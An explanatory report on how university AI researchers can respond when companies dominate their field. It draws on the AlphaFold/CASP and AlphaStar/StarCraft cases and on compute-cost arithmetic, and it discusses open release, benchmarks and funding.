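# How academic AI researchers can respond when a large company dominates their field

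## What does it mean for a company to dominate a research field?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research takes place in universities, in companies and, on a smaller scale, in government and non-profit laboratories. Universities led it for decades, and until 2014 they produced more notable machine-learning models each year than anyone else, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. But for 2025, the institute's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 87 notable models from companies and one from a university.

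A company dominates a research field when its resources let it set the field's agenda, hire its researchers or define its tests, so that university groups cannot match it on the field's main measure of progress. A rich company that publishes a great deal does not dominate the field if a small group can still beat it on that measure.

### How a modern model works

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

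The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. In post-training, developers refine the base model. One common method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images. Post-training needs less computing power but a lot of human labour. A university group that could never pretrain a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) may therefore still be able to fine-tune a strong one if it can get the weights.

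A model's developer decides how much of it outsiders can get. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may withhold the data and training code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and records of training. A closed model stays on the company's machines, and outsiders send it requests through the company's service, on the company's terms. Programmers usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

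Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Researchers often measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, the chip on which most models train. Fifty thousand of these chips running for sixty days provide 72 million GPU-hours. Ten New York universities spent two years and $340 million to acquire about 400 chips, according to the literary scholar Hollis Robbins in *Universities would prefer not to*. Doing 72 million GPU-hours of work on 400 comparable chips would take about twenty years.

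Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. Benchmarks and leaderboards give a field a shared idea of progress, though sometimes a poor one. Many common benchmarks are outdated or cover a narrow range of tasks, and some contain questions that were in the models' training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the resulting difference between test scores and real-world performance.

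### From inputs to outputs

The standard account of how companies gained the lead is *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. It argues that companies have pulled ahead of universities in the three things AI research now needs most, which are data, compute and skilled people.

Companies collect data almost as a by-product of doing business. WhatsApp's users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and no university runs a service on that scale. Compute depends on money. Eastwood points out in *Study*, MIT Sloan's account of the article, that the US government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI research in 2021, the same amount Google spent in 2019 on one AI laboratory, DeepMind. People tend to go where the data and chips are, because they need both to work on the largest models,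 and companies also pay better.

The inputs also reinforce one another. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that running one training job across thousands of chips takes dedicated engineers. University groups, where a doctoral student often works alone or in a small team, seldom employ them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a commercial loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. Universities have no equivalent. A successful paper may help win a grant, but the grant does not grow with the number of people who use the result.

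Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson then measured what had happened to hiring, publication and performance.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
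| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

The last row bears most directly on dominance because these fields measure progress by benchmarks. In sentiment analysis, the task of judging the emotional tone of a text, universities held the lead 77% of the time until 2017. From 2020, industry held it all of the time, alone or with university partners. The row on model size is less informative now than it was in 2021, when size was a fair stand-in for capability. Stanford HAI now reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

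Companies that control a field's results also come to control its direction. Young researchers who want to be noticed work on the tests that everybody watches. If those tests are industry's, Ahmed warned in Eastwood's account, postdocs will tend to follow industry's lead "instead of thinking about things differently". Other sciences have some protection from this. Thompson contrasts AI with drug research, where universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost while companies pay for clinical trials. Basic research and product development are harder to separate in AI. In 2017, for example, researchers at Google devised the transformer, the network design used in most of today's leading models. It was a basic scientific advance that went almost immediately into products.

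Compute has become more concentrated since 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This includes chips used to serve customers as well as those used for research. Epoch AI notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large owners for their compute. However, the shift of new PhDs toward industry has partly reversed. Industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada peaked at 77% in 2022 and has since fallen to about 63%, while academia's has risen to about 32%, according to figures cited by Robbins.

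### What a "notable model" is

Companies made 91.6% of the notable models of 2025. Of the other eight, five were joint work between companies and universities, one came from a university, and two came from other organizations. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) reports that universities had none the year before. These figures cover only who makes notable models, though people quote them as if they showed who does AI research.

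The list behind them is Epoch AI's, and Stanford HAI itself warns that it is a hand-made selection and no census. The rules appear in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. A model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
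- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance.

Epoch's staff can also add models of similar weight at their discretion.

Two of these conditions inherently favour companies, because a firm can meet the cost condition by spending and the user condition by already having a product. Besiroglu and colleagues recognised this problem in a related dataset and dropped the criteria based on wide use or prominent deployment. The universities' share of large-scale models still fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s, so counting users does not explain the decline. However, "large-scale" here means the top quarter of models by compute, where universities are weakest.

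The list includes only trained models. Epoch's examples of rejected entries include a historically important paper that was pure theory, and a study that used small models to examine how performance scales in board games and did not try to set a performance record. The rule also excludes datasets, benchmarks and most software. It leaves out FlashAttention, a Stanford technique that makes transformers run efficiently, and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that a Berkeley group built on users' votes. Robbins, a harsh critic of universities' response to AI, names both as consequential academic work.

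A count of papers gives nearly the opposite picture. Stanford HAI found that universities wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies wrote 11.5%. It also found that among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Those six must exclude papers that companies wrote jointly with others, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 100. The number may also have fallen partly because companies are publishing less of their best work. But universities write most AI papers, including most of the highly cited ones, so the field has not simply moved to industry, although the ability to build the most capable systems has.

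### One company, or a whole industry

"Industry dominates AI" can describe two different situations. A single company can enter a small academic field that already has its own problem and test, as DeepMind did with protein structure prediction, or industry as a whole can outgrow universities across AI.

When one company dominates a small field, academic researchers face a single rival with a single goal. Neighbouring questions may stay open because the company is mainly interested in the headline result. If academics still run the field's test, they keep some control over what counts as success. But the field depends heavily on the firm's decisions. The firm can release its model for everyone to use, or keep it closed and leave other researchers knowing that the problem has a solution they can't use. It may also lose interest and leave.

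When companies dominate AI as a whole, switching to another question protects a researcher less, since some company is probably working on that one too. But no single company controls the whole field. OpenAI produced 19 of the notable models of 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and a researcher who gets nothing from one company can often use another's open weights. Remedies for this broader dominance are more often collective, such as shared public computers or agreed access rights for outside testers, which few professors can bring about alone. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* points out that some computing research still needs only modest resources, so choosing a different topic can still help.

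### What industry's lead gives and what it costs

Thompson, whose article did much to raise the alarm, told MIT Sloan that industry's being better at AI research "isn't something to vilify", because it means cheaper and better products and services. Academics benefit too. Much of the field builds its models with PyTorch and TensorFlow, software libraries that came from Meta and Google. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that most university groups could not have afforded to develop. By Besiroglu and colleagues' count, the number of papers studying BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In a 2024 study listed in a literature table in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), Liang and colleagues found that papers from industrial teams were more likely to be highly cited and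 to disrupt earlier lines of work.

Critics, however, argue that corporate dominance skews the research agenda. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), a plea for US federal funding, grants that market dominance is "not intrinsically problematic" but objects that most resources will go to the problems that matter to large technology companies. The worry is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can observe what the field would have studied if universities had kept the lead. BERT, for example, saved academics a large expense, but it also drew dozens of research papers towards a model that Google had chosen to release.

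The evidence on secrecy is firmer. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and Stanford HAI counts only four with fully open-source code. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, from just 94 suitable papers, that those with only academic authors released their code about 81% of the time, compared with about 49% for those with only industry authors. Simon Chesterman, in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that recent breakthroughs increasingly rely on proprietary data and compute that universities cannot obtain on comparable terms. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), Stanford HAI's directors complain that DeepMind now holds back some papers for six months and publishes no technical details of its leading models. Many of these critics work in universities and would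 gain from the public money they ask for, so their numbers need careful scrutiny, but the numbers on secrecy hold up.

### Four aims that can pull apart

Whether a response to a company's dominance is good depends on its aim. The obvious aim is to produce knowledge that the world would otherwise have lacked or gained later. Researchers also have careers to consider, including publications, jobs and pay, and few will follow advice that ignores this.

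Another aim is public scrutiny of AI, which requires people outside the companies who can check their claims and find faults in their systems. The last aim is training students. The Stanford directors admit that universities lack the compute, the data and the mix of researchers and engineers to teach the building of large models properly. Frazier (2026) connects these two aims in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, arguing that when professors and students leave for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs make.

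A well-known case shows how the aims can conflict. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues, some of them Google employees, published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of the risks and shortcomings of large language models. The paper served public scrutiny, but one of its Google authors reportedly lost their job over it. Besiroglu and colleagues, who recount the episode, see it as a reason to leave such work to academics, especially tenured ones, whom a company cannot dismiss. But a tenured critic usually sees less of how a company builds its models, and a student who wants to learn to build them may learn more at the company than in the critic's group.

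## What happened when one company entered an established academic field?

Academics had worked on protein structure prediction for decades when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered the field in 2018. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the three-dimensional shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but finding the shape by experiment may take months or years, so researchers in this field try to compute it from the sequence. DeepMind won the first contest it entered, and two years later its results were so accurate that the contest's organisers declared the central problem solved for single proteins.

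Around the same time, DeepMind entered the much smaller academic field of building programs that play the strategy game StarCraft. The academics there had fewer alternatives to turn to.

### How CASP tests a prediction

In the 1980s and 1990s, published methods for predicting protein structures often failed when other scientists tried them on new proteins, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020). John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to bring more rigour. CASP is a blind assessment, meaning a test in which no entrant knows the answers and the organisers are independent of the entrants.

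Every two years, experimental laboratories tell CASP about structures they have solved, or soon will, but have not made public. CASP releases the amino-acid sequences, and teams have several weeks to submit a predicted structure for each. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made which prediction. The rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) bar assessors from entering the parts they judge. A team that submits no abstract describing its method gets no recognition from the assessors and no conference talk.

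The best-known score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The scorer lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within a given distance of its true position. The score averages this percentage over four distances, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Random predictions score about 20. A score of about 50 means that the overall shape is right, and scores above 90 require the fine details to be right too. Because the score covers the whole protein, a prediction can score well and still be wrong in the small pocket where a drug would bind.

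### DeepMind's results in 2018 and 2020

The academics' main clue to a protein's shape came from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other. By comparing related sequences from many organisms, researchers could guess which parts of the chain lie close together. Around 2016, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago showed that deep neural networks made these guesses much more accurate. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a method that predicted the distances between amino acids, not just whether they touched.

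DeepMind's first AlphaFold also predicted distances, but it kept more information by giving a probability for every range of distances between each pair of amino acids. The program combined these probabilities into a smooth mathematical surface whose lowest point corresponded to the most likely structure, then moved downhill to find it.

AlphaFold came first in the 2018 category for proteins with new kinds of fold, ahead of Yang Zhang's academic group. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed that year, calculated that Zhang's method had improved on the previous round by about as much as expected from recent rounds, and AlphaFold by nearly twice as much. AlphaFold gave the best prediction for about a third of the targets. When AlQuraishi included proteins with known relatives, Zhang's group was not far behind.

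DeepMind won by a far larger margin in 2020. It had rebuilt the system so that a single network predicted the finished structure from the related sequences, and training could adjust every part of the network to improve that prediction. AlQuraishi reported in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 and the best prediction on 88 of 97 targets. Moult said it scored around 90 on moderately difficult proteins, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second.

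AlQuraishi had not expected most scores to pass 90 until the late 2020s. He checked whether the median hid many bad predictions and found that only five of 93 scored below 70. Three of those five proteins were parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold2 did not model. For the other two, the experimental structures came from a technique often used on floppy proteins with no single well-defined shape.

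### AlQuraishi's two essays

AlQuraishi wrote that he went to the 2018 meeting "feeling melancholy" and found that most academics there shared his unease. By his account, people first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them, then felt relief that its ideas resembled their own, and finally attributed its success to Google's money. He did not think money was a sufficient explanation, and guessed that about half of AlphaFold's advantage came from simple, good ideas and half from engineering.

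AlQuraishi argued that academic science had organised itself badly. Dozens of groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, had lost to a team of about ten. Xu had the better distance predictions and Zhang the better folding software. AlQuraishi thought that the two together might have rivalled AlphaFold, though he admitted that this was speculative. But the groups worked in secret and shared their discoveries only after each CASP, so they learned from one another only once every two years. Academic labs also had almost no well-paid software engineers. His diagnosis points to a drawback of CASP that its admirers seldom mention, which is that the contest kept researchers honest about their results but also gave them a reason to hold those results back. He wanted to keep CASP and add standard datasets on which groups could test and publish between rounds.

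He was harsher about drug companies. They had far more staff than DeepMind and far more reason to care about proteins, yet an outsider had beaten them. He asked readers to imagine a drug company winning an image-recognition contest while the technology companies barely noticed. By 2020 he accepted that structure prediction would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, since most of the cost comes at later stages. That weakens any claim that the companies had missed an obvious profit, but not his other complaint, that they had neglected the kind of basic research that attracts talented people.

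In 2020 he turned his criticism on DeepMind. Two years earlier its researchers had given two talks detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the work, and had freely answered questions at their poster. He wrote that the 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk" and warned that withholding details could use up the goodwill DeepMind had earned.

The second essay also explains why DeepMind had won. Its researchers were professionals who stayed for years, had little administration to do and worked towards one goal. The summary of AlphaFold2 listed 18 joint first authors, which would be very unusual in a university, where each student needs a result of their own. But AlQuraishi argued that if the same progress had taken ten years, several labs would have published a range of ideas along the way, some of them useful for other problems. Once a problem has a solution, journals have little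 interest in a different one. He still preferred having AlphaFold2 to having those papers.

He advised academics to work out which problems DeepMind would choose next. It liked problems with a clear score, plenty of data and a chance of headlines, so he expected it to go after protein complexes. He thought the binding of small drug molecules would be hard to solve fully, because the data were poor and companies often kept them private. The movement of a protein as it folds seemed safe from DeepMind for at least five years. For those who stayed in areas where DeepMind competed, he suggested publishing between CASP rounds and building general tools that would stay useful after any one contest. He added that people who did science mainly to improve the world had little reason to duplicate what DeepMind was likely to do anyway.

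### Rebuilding AlphaFold2 and working next door to it

Before DeepMind published its full paper, Minkyung Baek and colleagues in Baker's group used the ideas in the conference talk to build RoseTTAFold, whose accuracy approached AlphaFold2's. They published it in *Science* in July 2021. DeepMind's paper appeared in *Nature* on the same day, with code and a trained model that other researchers could run. This release largely settled AlQuraishi's complaint, about seven months after he made it.

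DeepMind did not release AlphaFold2's training code, however, so outsiders could use the model but could not easily retrain it. Gustaf Ahdritz, AlQuraishi and colleagues wrote the missing code. Their model, OpenFold (2022), matched AlphaFold2's accuracy, and they could experiment with how it was trained. They found that the network still predicted well after training on deliberately narrow samples of proteins. A replication like this can answer questions that the company's release leaves open, even though the company built the model first.

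In 2023, Baker's group adapted RoseTTAFold into RFdiffusion, a program that generates proteins that do not exist in nature. Protein design was the most successful of the neighbouring problems. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, and Baker received the other half for protein design. Baker's group was working on design well before DeepMind entered the field, and published its first entirely new protein fold in 2003. His case is therefore better evidence for having a second problem under way before a company arrives than for finding one afterwards.

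Other researchers used the predictions. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who assessed entries in 2020, had spent a decade trying to find the structure of one bacterial protein, and his laboratory got it in half an hour using AlphaFold2's model. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues applied AlphaFold2 and its version for complexes to 2,812 sets of viral proteins. They grouped the confident predictions by how the proteins fit together, and 471 of the 1,598 groups resembled no interface known from experiments. The team included university researchers and staff from NVIDIA and DeepMind.

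AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that many people would leave the field. Some may have left, but the wider community of protein modellers has grown. Colbert (2026) reports in *Science, Connection, and Community* that RosettaCon, the meeting of researchers who use and develop the Rosetta modelling software, drew more than 600 people in person and online in August 2026, its largest attendance so far. The figure includes people who design proteins or work on other problems, so we cannot use it to determine how many structure predictors had to change direction.

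### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, a drug developer, published AlphaFold 3, which predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. This time *Nature* published the paper without the code. Outsiders could use a web server that limited daily use and the choice of molecules, while Isomorphic and its partners kept the full system, as In Vivo's *Isomorphic Boasts Its Latest AI Tool* noted.

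More than a thousand scientists signed an open letter objecting that *Nature* had set aside its own policy on sharing code and that other researchers could not properly check the claims or build on them. The journal's editors replied that much company research never reaches peer review and that journals should encourage firms to submit it. The editors have a fair point about how little companies publish, but their approach gives the largest exemptions to the researchers with the strongest commercial interests. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November 2024. Academics could also request the model's weights for non-commercial use.

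By then other groups were already rebuilding the system from the published description. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely, in November. According to *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026), the OpenFold group released its own version, OpenFold3, in October 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, produced another. Companies as well as academics made these open reproductions, which depended on several well-funded groups wanting a version that DeepMind did not control and on a paper detailed enough to copy.

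Isomorphic has since made further progress in private. Its drug-design system, IsoDDE, is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on drug-like molecules bound to proteins that differ greatly from the training data, according to company figures in The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. Because Isomorphic has customers for its predictions, it has less need to prove them in a public contest.

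### After DeepMind moved on

In late July 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year, including projects built around Gemini, Google's general AI model. Nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company, and Jumper was going to Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, said that the laboratory had organised itself around grand challenges with concrete goals for nine years, and that "the strategy has evolved".

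The obvious danger for a field that depends on a company's model is that the company may stop maintaining it, withdraw the service or lose the people who understand it. DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team, but the damage looks small. The prediction server and the public database of more than 200 million structures are still available. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Moult said he doubted there would be any serious effect, "because other people are now doing it, too". Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose earlier work helped lead to AlphaFold, said she would have done the same as DeepMind, since it had finished what it set out to do.

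Their calm depends on what DeepMind had already released. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of laboratories have downloaded, or a method that several groups have rebuilt. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which is outside Google, hosts the public database. The server could be withdrawn more easily, because the company pays to run it. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little revenue. In August 2026, Google announced that he would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Other fields may get less from a different company, or from the same company under different managers.

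Structural biology still had unsolved problems after DeepMind's work. The accuracy of predicted complexes jumped in 2022, but results from the 2024 round of CASP suggested a plateau. The organisers responded by focusing the 2026 round on areas where deep learning still fails or falls short, such as antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins that switch between shapes. Two of these match AlQuraishi's 2020 forecast of what would stay hard.

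University teams have done well on the remaining problems. Researchers from Boston University and Stony Brook University won CASP's protein-complexes category in 2024, and their antibody predictions beat the rest of the field by a wide margin, according to Boston University's *Vajda, Kozakov and colleagues part of CASP-winning team in protein multimers category*. Laufer Center's *Dima Kozakov success during the CASP16!* quotes the assessors as calling the antibody results "significantly better than AlphaFold". The team combined deep learning with knowledge of physics to improve on AlphaFold 3. Both accounts come from the winners' own institutions, but CASP ranked the teams.

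In the 2026 round, a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. Mao and Yang (2026) cite the supercomputing centre as their source in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. The team ran several prediction engines side by side on an exascale supercomputer and selected the best candidate structures. An academic group can therefore lead the field again, though this one needed a national supercomputer.

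CASP has run on modest public funding. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025), the organisers' paper on the 2024 round, lists one funder, an institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows $638,990 for 2024 and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. CASP went ahead in 2026, and its website still lists the NIH institute as sponsor. But one expiring grant is insecure funding for a test that DeepMind, Isomorphic's rivals and a hundred academic groups have all relied on.

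### StarCraft after AlphaStar

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Ben Weber, who had worked on the game as a doctoral student, challenged researchers around 2009 to build a program that could match professionals. Academic competitions followed, and the programs improved but stayed well below professional level. In January 2019, DeepMind showed that its program AlphaStar could beat professional players at StarCraft II.

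Critics pointed out that the matches used one map and one of the game's three factions, and that AlphaStar could act faster and more precisely than a person. Weber expected more training to overcome such limits, and declared StarCraft "a solved problem" in *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?* (2019), written days after the matches. The verdict was early but held up fairly well. By October 2019, AlphaStar could play all three factions under tighter speed limits and ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's public ladder, though it still could not beat everyone.

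Weber was working for the games company Zynga by then. He thought that academics who wanted to tackle the biggest open challenges had their best chance at a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI, though he worried about who would then train the next generation. To those who stayed he made five recommendations:

- choose smaller problems;
- publish code and data so that others can reproduce the work;
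- test programs against people;
- look for ways to learn with less compute;
- return to transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another.

The case for smaller problems and less compute has held up best. In 2021, Shengyi Huang and colleagues released Gym-µRTS, a simplified strategy game for research. Their best program trained in about 60 hours on one machine with a single graphics processor. DeepMind had trained each of AlphaStar's twelve final agents on 32 of Google's own AI chips for 44 days, or roughly 400,000 chip-hours in all. The small game is much easier, and a good result in it does not carry over to StarCraft, but a student can run the experiment, change one thing and run it again. The same year, Weirui Ye and colleagues from Tsinghua University and Berkeley built on a method DeepMind had published to create EfficientZero, which beat the average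 human score on a set of Atari games after only two hours of play in each.

Testing programs against people also helped, partly because it exposed weaknesses that machine opponents had missed. Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2019 that programs trained with copies of themselves cooperated badly with humans in a simple cooking game. Open code made a more striking result possible in Go, a board game that most people thought had little left to research after DeepMind's victories. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any human. Skilled human players could learn its strategy and use it themselves. Researchers could not have tested AlphaStar this way, since DeepMind did not release the trained program. Weber had already complained that nobody knew how outsiders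 could test their own programs against it.

Transfer learning was the recommendation that helped academics least. The idea was sound, but much of the visible progress came from very large models trained on many tasks at once, such as DeepMind's Gato (2022), and universities lacked the resources to work at that scale. All these examples are successes picked in hindsight, so they show that Weber's advice could work but are little evidence of how often it did. Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, who also study games, later drew up a longer list of strategies for academics in this position.

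### Why the protein researchers had more left

Protein researchers kept control of their test, CASP. Because DeepMind could not set the conditions, its victory was believable, and so was the antibody result that beat AlphaFold four years later. CASP's organisers could also shift attention to unsolved problems once the old one was largely done. In StarCraft, DeepMind staged its own demonstration and chose the map and the factions. Its later games on the public ladder were a fairer test, but DeepMind and the game's publisher controlled them, and academics could not enter a rival on equal terms. Many AI leaderboards today also lack CASP's protection against control by a competitor.

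Published methods mattered in both fields, but only where researchers had enough computing power to use them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 128 of its chips for several weeks. That was a lot for a university, but a determined group with partners could manage it. Few academics could repeat AlphaStar's training, even with the published paper. Access to code also had effects that the protein researchers could not have planned. RoseTTAFold, for example, became the basis of a design program.

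The biggest difference between protein structure prediction and StarCraft may have been that protein researchers had other worthwhile problems nearby. Biologists wanted to know about complexes, drugs and new proteins whether or not anyone had solved single chains. A stronger StarCraft program had few users outside the game, and once DeepMind had reached professional level, researchers had to find a new reason for their work. Protein researchers may not keep their advantage. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents already predict structures reasonably well when they can search the databases, though much less well without them. The next powerful entrant may be a general model that wasn't built for biology.

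These explanations are plausible, but two cases cannot show which ones matter, because the protein field had all three advantages. DeepMind also chose both problems, partly because success was easy to measure. Fields with vaguer goals may never attract such a rival, or may be unable to tell whether it has won. No one has counted the students who gave up on either subject. The researchers whose later work is easy to follow, such as Baker and AlQuraishi, had their own laboratories and could change direction far more easily than a doctoral student three years into a method that AlphaFold2 had just made obsolete.

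## Can university groups compete on scale, alone or by pooling resources?

In 2022, OpenAI trained a program to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, which takes thousands of small actions in the right order. The training occupied 720 graphics processors for nine days. Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), in *Choose Your Weapon*, use the example to warn fellow academics about trying to match companies on scale. The arithmetic is simple:

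720 chips × 9 days × 24 hours = 155,520 GPU-hours

At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $389,000. A $50,000 grant for cloud computing buys 20,000 GPU-hours, or 13% of the run. Big experiments also seldom work the first time, and three full attempts would cost nearly $1.2 million. According to the essay, a published success usually follows months or years of prototypes and failed starts.

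Owning chips is cheaper than renting them, but a small machine is still too slow for large projects. In 2024, a machine with eight A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). With constant use, owning would cost about $0.57 per GPU-hour and renting $1.86. But a project that needs 155,520 GPU-hours would take more than two years on eight chips, and few doctoral students can wait that long for one result.

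Training runs have grown since 2022. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, was one of the strongest fully open models of 2025. Ai2 trained the largest version on about 1,000 H100 chips for 56 days. A company training a frontier model might use 50,000 chips for 60 days. The costs in the table assume the same hourly rate per chip for all three runs, although newer chips do more work in an hour.

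| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | Share that $50,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Minecraft program (2022) | 155,520 | $389,000 | 13% |
| OLMo 3, largest version (2025) | 1.4 million | $3.4 million | 1.5% |
| 50,000 chips for sixty days | 72 million | $180 million | 0.03% |

### Doctoral students and engineers

Even with the money, a typical university laboratory would struggle to carry out a large training run. Most of its members are doctoral students, who need several first-author papers within a few years to get a job. A large training project can occupy the whole team for a year and yield one paper with one first author. Much of the work is software engineering, which is essential to the project's success but earns little academic credit. Besiroglu and colleagues note, for example, that when chips fail during a long run, dedicated engineers often have to fix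 the problem by hand. Togelius and Yannakakis conclude that large projects and academic careers are "simply not compatible".

Journals and conferences already accept joint first authors, and DeepMind's AlphaFold2 team had 18 of them, but hiring committees may not know how to judge one person's contribution among so many. A department could count a documented contribution to a shared model as a thesis chapter, or promote people for software that others use. Either change would cost little money, but a department that made it alone would put its students at risk, because most of them look for jobs elsewhere.

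Togelius and Yannakakis want universities to stop making grant income a condition of hiring and promotion, and to stop expecting a steady stream of papers at the top conferences, where company laboratories have the advantage. They also want universities to reward risky projects, even those that fail. These changes would help a professor with an unusual idea more than an engineer who keeps a training system running for three years and then needs a permanent post.

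Public funders have started to pay for engineers. In August 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. Under its call for proposals, regional groups raise money for the machines from companies, charities and local government, while NSF pays for technical staff who help researchers use them. This division is sensible because donors like to pay for hardware but seldom want to pay salaries. The staff will serve many projects, though, so a group that wants to train its own large model still has to find people to work on it full time.

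### Does more compute bring more influence?

Two large studies suggest that compute and influence are only weakly linked. If influence depended mainly on compute, most academics would have little hope of it.

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified 5,889 papers about foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, among 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract hardware details from each paper and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while total processing speed, which gives newer chips more weight, correlated more strongly.

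The team also looked at 613 rejected or withdrawn papers from one conference, ICLR. These had used somewhat less compute on average than accepted papers, but the two distributions were very similar. The team still concludes that more GPU power makes publication at a top venue more likely, a stronger claim than this comparison can support.

The data are also incomplete. Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. The team could compare the paper with the author's own answer in 140 cases, and in 46% of those the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some of the extra GPUs were probably used for experiments that were never published.

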